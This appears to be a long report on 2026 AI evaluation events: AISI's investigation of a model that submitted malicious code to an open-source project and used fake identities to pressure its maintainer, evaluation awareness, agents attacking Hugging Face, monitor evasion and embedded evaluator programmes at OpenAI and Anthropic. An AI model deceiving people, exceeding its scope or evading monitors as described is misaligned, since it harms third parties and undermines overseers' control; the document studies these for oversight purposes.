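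AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

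AISI based its first explanation partly on records of the test. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told it to stay off the open internet or not to deceive people. But Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake could not fully explain its behavior. AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

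AISI then ran experiments to find out, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a transcript gets too long for the model to process, the agent continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. For each edited version, they let the model continue the task in a simulation without internet access and separately asked it whether attacking would be harmful or out of scope.

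After about four edits, Mythos 5's output described the attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time. But even after 16 edits, the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file that many human programmers keep for their AI assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found pointed towards the maintainer being simulated, whereas random mistakes would have gone in both directions. They call this "motivated reasoning". Their finding agrees closely with what Anthropic found in its own incidents.

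### Why did the newer models behave better?

Both organisations also tested newer Claude models in simulated versions of the incidents. The table compares the three models that appear in both sets of results.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target | Anthropic: willing to take a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
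| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

The columns come from different scenarios and count different actions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. AISI used 100 varied scenarios based on its own incident, while Anthropic recreated the test in which Mythos 5 had attacked PyPI. In both, the newer models did much better than Mythos 5.

Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible. It looked through its released models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found that biased reasoning had generally become less common. In an experiment, it also added more alignment training (exercises meant to teach a model to behave as intended), and biased reasoning fell on a test it had kept out of training. This is fairly good evidence that the training helps, but it doesn't show what went wrong with Mythos 5. Biased reasoning appeared in the training records but didn't become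 more common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

Järviniemi and colleagues were more doubtful about the improvement. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect they were being tested for alignment, and models that suspected this generally did not attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. AISI could not confidently say whether the newer models have better values or are just better at spotting this kind of test.

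The reasons the models gave don't settle the question either. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This looks like an improvement in alignment, but a model that thinks somebody is checking its alignment would probably also say that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between the two organisations, which is a bit too strong for Anthropic's September findings and AISI's report. AISI argued only that its tests couldn't separate the two explanations, not that the training had failed. Anthropic itself doubted how far its results would carry over to the real world. In its simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating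 that their environment was simulated.

The two kinds of awareness can distort a test in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack when it otherwise wouldn't, so the test overstates the danger, while a model that thinks the test is about alignment may hold back, so the test understates it. Anthropic's caution was mostly about the first problem and AISI's mostly about the second. Both can affect the same model, so an evaluator can't correct for them by simply raising or lowering the score.

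The organisations also had different information. AISI could rerun the models it tested and see their full chains of thought, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. This was enough to show that Mythos 5 reasoned badly and that its answers didn't match its actions. But AISI wrote that it lacked the training information and experimental data needed to explain the causes confidently. Anthropic had both, but it also had an obvious interest in concluding that its newer training works.

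A better test would start with two copies of the same model, give only one of them the extra alignment training, and measure how often each copy attacks and how often it suspects it is being tested. If the trained copy attacked less without suspecting tests more often, the improvement would be hard to attribute to evaluation awareness. Anthropic's experiment already covers part of this test. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review, but METR would need Anthropic's training records, or Anthropic's help, to carry out the rest.

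## Evaluators working inside AI companies (autumn 2026)

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside an AI company, with access to its systems and staff, while still employed by an outside organisation. METR had already tried this for its first Frontier Risk Report, when one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic. The idea got much more support after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

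On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) explains that Amodei wanted evaluators inside the companies so that outsiders could confirm a slowdown was real. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter, cites similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

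By early December, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations and was publicly arguing with one of them about how much access the company had promised.

### Why the final checkpoint is too late

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow.

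Testing the final checkpoint is too late because companies often use a model internally long before they release it. During that time, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or poison its successor's training. Apollo gives the example of the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from an internal model and arose too early in development for final-checkpoint testing to catch.

Testing only the model is too narrow because much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Suppose two companies use identical copies of a model. One monitors every agent and has someone on call to shut down suspicious ones, while the other forgot to connect its monitor to the agents that run its training jobs. Tests of the model would give the same results at both companies, although the second is in more danger.

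Apollo's other argument is about evaluation awareness, which it had already warned in May could undermine the evidence from tests (Apollo Research, 2026). In August, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found a related effect when it gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models no longer did, which makes the effect harder to spot.

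This could be a particular problem for embedded evaluators, because a model they query from inside a company may mistake them for staff. But they can read records of the model's ordinary work, which most outside testers can't. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced by random sampling, because it doesn't help anyone anticipate problems. Evaluators probably need to run tests as well as read records.

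Evaluators still need to test the final checkpoint, since that is what the public gets. ARC's 2023 tests of GPT-4 were weak partly because they covered only earlier versions.

A company could also do all of this itself. Apollo Research concedes that developers know more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn, but argues for involving outsiders anyway. An independent group can read sensitive records and publish only its conclusion, which makes a company's claim more credible without revealing its secrets. Understanding scheming also takes skills that developers don't need for building products, so one group can develop them and use them at several companies. That saves effort only if outside assessments become normal practice. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the case of OpenAI's internal model is strong evidence for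 it.

### Starting from the developer's claims

An evaluator with access to a whole company still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. All four are about subversion, which Apollo defines as a model's attempt to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors.

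The table adds an invented example of evidence against each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A training task on which models scored higher after they disabled a safety check |
| Strong tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest the model has no tendency towards subversion | A realistic test in which the model sabotages its own monitor |
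| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | One confirmed attempt in the company's logs |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | A sabotage attempt with harmless-looking written reasoning |

The evaluator needs different records for the claim in each row. An evaluator with only the finished model can work on the second claim and part of the fourth. Checking the first requires the training tasks and the company's method of scoring them, and checking the third requires logs of internal use.

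The claims also depend on one another. If a company relies on monitors that read a model's reasoning, clean logs support the third claim only as far as the fourth is true. A model that could plan sabotage without writing anything suspicious would produce equally clean logs. An evaluator should therefore test the monitors before giving clean logs much weight.

All four claims are much easier to refute than to verify. For example, one confirmed subversion attempt would disprove the claim that a model never made one, but reading a million transcripts without finding an attempt would not prove it. In practice, "verified" can only mean that a thorough search with known limits found no counterexample.

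The definition of subversion also matters a lot. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how an automatic scorer worked. Their attack on an outside company was very serious, but it isn't clear that this counts as undermining OpenAI's control of its models. Their message board might count, because it got around the isolation between agents. An evaluator could therefore honestly confirm a narrow claim about subversion at a company whose agents were doing other kinds of damage.

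Apollo and OpenAI had already done joint research related to the first claim. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this work showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over the user's instructions, or over what OpenAI's leaders say they want. An evaluator needs checkpoints from several stages of training to see such a trend.

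### Testing whether the record is complete

On October 14, METR proposed a two-part assessment. Evaluators would first survey a company's record of misbehaviour by its models, then test whether that record understates the risk.

The second part is necessary because a record contains only what a person or monitor noticed. Suppose a company's monitor has flagged 40 genuine cases of an agent trying to get around a restriction. An evaluator could plant 50 similar cases among the company's transcripts and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 30, or 60%, the 40 known cases suggest a true total of about 67 (40 ÷ 0.6).

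That estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted cases, the monitor's real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, which would put the total between about 53 and 89. The estimate also assumes that the planted cases are as hard to catch as the real ones. Evaluators can easily imitate the kinds of misbehaviour they know about, so they will tend to plant cases that the monitor was designed to find. If agents misbehave in a way nobody has thought of, the monitor may miss all of it, making the estimate much too low.

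Evaluators can reduce this problem by reading some transcripts that the monitor did not flag, or by searching them with a different method. They can also try to provoke the behaviour in earlier checkpoints. They need raw transcripts and models they can run for this work, so a company's own list of incidents would not be enough.

OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, training and testing transcripts, and monitoring records from that run. Within the agreed limits, it sets its own priorities and can repeat its searches and experiments. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let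 METR reassess its monitoring, which METR recently tested for weaknesses.

METR's approach depends less than Apollo's on which claims the developer chooses, because it starts with what the models did. Apollo's is better at exposing missing evidence. If a company has no evidence about whether training rewarded subversion, an evaluator who has to give a verdict on that claim will notice, whereas a survey of known misbehaviour could easily miss the gap. The two approaches can use many of the same records, and OpenAI has agreed to host both.

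### What evaluators asked for

On September 18, six days after the pledges by Amodei and Altman, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Stephen Casper. Some of the signatories work for organisations that do embedded evaluations, including METR and Transluce. AI Evaluator Forum sets five minimum conditions:

- **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators must keep full editorial control, and no payment may depend on what they find.
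- **Several evaluators.** Companies should embed more than one organisation, with different expertise, and encourage them to say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They should also be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies should not sue evaluators or threaten their funding because of unflattering conclusions.
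- **Access.** Evaluators should get the systems, data, tools and physical spaces that senior employees use for similar risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff one-on-one.

The letter accepts only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. It also says embedded evaluation should not replace public transparency or access for other researchers.

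It helps to have several evaluators, partly because an evaluator can get too close to a company. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A second organisation might raise problems that the first had become too comfortable to mention, though this helps less if both spend their time with the same staff.

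Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is no better than giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done. He exaggerates, since Thiel found the abuse images in LAION-5B by searching data without help from LAION's staff. But Thiel knew exactly what to look for, which an evaluator new to a large company often doesn't. An engineer can point out in five minutes which of several monitoring systems the company actually uses. Such contact with staff makes embedded work useful, but it also makes capture more likely. Shorter stays reduce that risk but leave less time to learn how the company works.

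### What the companies offered

Amodei promised evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, along with the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. This seems too strong, because METR's earlier reviews were useful despite redactions. Edwards's worry is harder to answer. She expected redaction decisions to be political and commercial, and a company can often find a commercial reason to remove something embarrassing.

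METR has done most of the work at Anthropic so far. It agreed to investigate the four incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In October it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and in November it published a redacted report.

OpenAI was more specific about its terms. On September 22, it published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less sense for a finding that a company trained a model badly. In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought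 control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

| Evaluator | Team and time | What it assesses | What it can publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | OpenAI can request redactions, and must formally confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
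| METR | Two planned assessments | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | One report, about released models only | OpenAI can request redactions and decides on any further access |
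| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers working at OpenAI | The internals of models, in order to monitor and debug training runs | Lessons and findings as the work continues | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms unusually clearly. Transluce's staff can query a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also see some of OpenAI's nonpublic tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from its safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough). OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace, but Transluce takes no payment for itself.

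Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. This is the most serious restriction, because the main argument for embedded evaluation is that models the public never sees can be dangerous. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, it could not say so in its public report, so readers can't take the absence of such findings as evidence that internal models are safe. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers would know.

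Apollo can't publish a claim on an OpenAI employee's word alone. If an engineer says, for example, that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and report what it finds, or it can ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from office rumours, and the company would have to answer for a false formal statement. But without records to check, Apollo may have to leave out what it learned.

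Apollo regards its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the deal. Transluce has a similar right and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Without these rights, readers might assume that an evaluator had looked everywhere and found nothing, although the rights themselves don't produce evidence about a model.

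Goodfire's role is different from the others'. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve their models. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in favour of its independence. Still, if a group helps debug a training run and later reports on how well the run went, it is partly checking its own work.

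### Does this count as employee-like access?

Transluce said that its access in its own pilot was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Many of OpenAI's critics say the same about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

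Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule matters most for employees who want to report a problem without their managers finding out. OpenAI's terms are stricter than those Anthropic accepted in 2025, when it let METR contact volunteers privately.

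OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use the formal process to confirm what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI's announcement describes far more access than evaluators usually get, including access to source code, training data and checkpoints.

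OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but insists that it doesn't meet the pledge. He seems right about the pledge, since "employee-like" must at least include being able to talk to colleagues without asking permission.

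The argument got worse once the work was due to begin. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while talks continued.

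The word "initial" could explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI and Apollo had planned the assessment in two stages, so OpenAI might have meant to start with a small part and add the rest later. But OpenAI had announced that the first stage would include multiple models and checkpoints, along with monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. If Meinke's description is accurate, the assessment's scope was narrower than OpenAI had announced, even for that stage.

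With access to only one part of one model's training, Apollo could check that part for rewards for subversion. It could say almost nothing about whether models had attempted subversion in internal use, and it would have little evidence about the other two of its four claims. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's researchers think the limits could prevent them from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating on December 5, so the final scope may be wider.

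Of the open letter's conditions, the programme best meets the one on having several evaluators. Transluce's terms also meet the condition on payment and let it go directly to a board committee. However, OpenAI can redact "other non-public information" from Transluce's report, a much broader category than the letter allows, and the access is well short of a senior employee's.

The evaluators accepted these terms knowing they were limited. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details. If the evaluators had refused, the public would have had no outside evidence from this programme, but accepting could make narrow access the norm and gives OpenAI a programme to cite when lawmakers ask about oversight. OpenAI has argued that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced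 models and that outside organisations can do it instead. Faisal says that argument gets weaker if the organisations OpenAI chose can't get the access they need.

### Keeping secrets

Companies have good reason to limit access, because each person who can see training data or model weights adds to the risk of a leak. In 2024, Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards. Evaluators can run their experiments through an interface that never gives them a copy of the weights, work at the company's offices on machines that can't send data elsewhere, and sign contracts with penalties for disclosure, as financial auditors do. The interface prevents evaluators from stealing the weights but not from remembering a training method, so companies have to rely mostly on contracts to keep their methods secret.

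OpenAI uses a version of all three. The assessors work in a secure environment on site, Transluce uses devices that OpenAI supplies, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. Given these measures, the risk of leaks is a weak argument against letting evaluators read more records on the same machines, though it is a better argument against letting them take records home.

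Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may need to keep its test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them. Transluce can run some of its own tests at OpenAI, but OpenAI may be able to see tests run on its equipment, so Transluce might have to write new questions for the next assessment. Working remotely would not remove the problem. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards for remote evaluations that protect the evaluators as well as the developer's data.

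Companies must also consider how secure the evaluators' own systems are. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key to a company's online service, which let them use its public AI models but not unreleased ones. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR for weaknesses. The incidents show that criminals or spies already consider evaluators worth attacking, and an organisation that holds confidential records from several companies would be a more valuable target than METR was then. This is another reason to keep the records on the developer's premises.

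A company's own employees can also leak information, though the two sides disagree about what counts as a leak. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in a dispute that involved an accusation of sharing confidential information with METR. One of the three had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. From the company's point of view, an employee who decides alone what to tell an outsider makes every confidentiality agreement unreliable, and the approved lists and formal statements in the November agreements are a reasonable response.

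The dismissed researchers said afterwards that they worried OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluation. The former technical contact later called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get real employee-level access, rather than just being hired for a specific job.

The dismissals, whether or not they were justified, could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over confidential information may say only what a manager has cleared, even in conversations that the agreement allows. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

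## Two reviews of one risk report with different access (October and November 2026)

Evaluators who ask AI companies for more access assume that it leads to better assessments. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report offer some evidence on this. For the first review, on misalignment, METR read only the internal version of the report. For the second, on automated research, it also had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. METR agreed both times that the risk was low, but it had little confidence in that conclusion in the first review. In the second, it thought Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company said it had not reached.

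### Anthropic's argument in August

Anthropic published the 186-page report on August 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the report covers the period to July 15 and discloses an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish good models from better ones.

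Anthropic based its misalignment case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unnoticed, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so its case depends heavily on that misalignment being very unlikely.

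Anthropic gave four arguments that hidden misalignment was "very unlikely", each weaker than that conclusion. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each made hidden misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training processes and its review of how it trained the new models each made it "somewhat unlikely". Four such arguments can add up to "very unlikely" if they are independent, but these may not be. If Anthropic's tests can't detect a certain kind of hidden misalignment, they probably missed it in the earlier models too, in which case the first two arguments would both fail.

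### The October review

METR published its review of this case on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators and expect future reviews to have different terms.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have revealed a higher risk. A reassuring result from such methods is weak evidence, since it would probably have been much the same if the models had been more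 dangerous.

The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since an account of what a monitor misses could help people or models evade it, but the omission made the company's safeguards look better than METR judged them to be. METR could tell the public only that the omission had this effect.

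Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all of its conclusions.

An argument that rests on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each new model. How quickly it weakens depends on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which METR was studying at the time.

### Eleven weeks of access

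The second review came out on November 5 with a much longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

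METR worked from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got the chance to run those models itself. Its review was therefore almost purely outside-the-box, and it had to trust that the scores were accurate. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected.

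METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could measure progress inside the company directly. An outsider would have to use the release date, which can be months later, and could not place a model that was never released on the timeline at all.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

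Both versions use item response theory, a statistical method best known from school examinations. In its common form, it gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability is one point higher should score 73%. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so it can compare models that took different tests.

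The formula also shows why saturation is a problem. A model five points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.3%, and one six points above it 99.8%. A one-point gain of the same size raises the score from 50% to 73% for a model that starts at the benchmark's difficulty, but near the top of the scale a few badly written questions could hide it. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

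To detect acceleration, Anthropic plots the models' scores over time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. For example, if scores had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

METR found that ratio, which means that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as previously took two years. The result changes considerably under other assumptions.

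| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The second row is the most troubling. A ratio of slopes makes sense only if a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which depends on the assumed relative difficulty of the tasks. If the scale is stretched at the top, steady progress looks like acceleration. Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right. The confidence interval in the first row reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it does not cover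 this problem.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The comparison period could also exaggerate the change, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. But the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. An outsider with scores only for released models would have had less evidence for judging this.

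METR's overall judgement also drew on the interviews and on internal evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Scripps News, summarises the judgement as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That is broader than what METR found, since METR was uncertain how far benchmark progress carries over to other work.

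### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Outsiders can only estimate how much compute a company uses, so this finding depended on the internal data.

The other explanations were harder to separate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress had doubled and the causes simply add up, an 80% share means Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

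Staff also voted with emoji in informal polls on the company's Slack. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose a project needs ten weeks of staff work and ten weeks of waiting for training runs. If the staff work goes 12 times faster, the project takes just under 11 weeks instead of 20, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

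AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

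The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers would reasonably have taken it to mean that the company was well below two, when its own staff thought it could be above two.

The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and it is plausible that automation by AI is the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

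METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, before the risk is high.

Anthropic was preparing that autumn to sell shares to the public. In the first days of November, it wrote in the required filing with the American securities regulator that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. On November 6 she wrote that, from her reading of the public version and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

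In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one. Anthropic therefore did not have to accept METR's view that the July models might have met the threshold, and the disagreement about those models remains.

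Anthropic's caution about July is defensible. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had progressed faster in an earlier period, the ratio under the policy would be lower than METR's.

### What the extra access added

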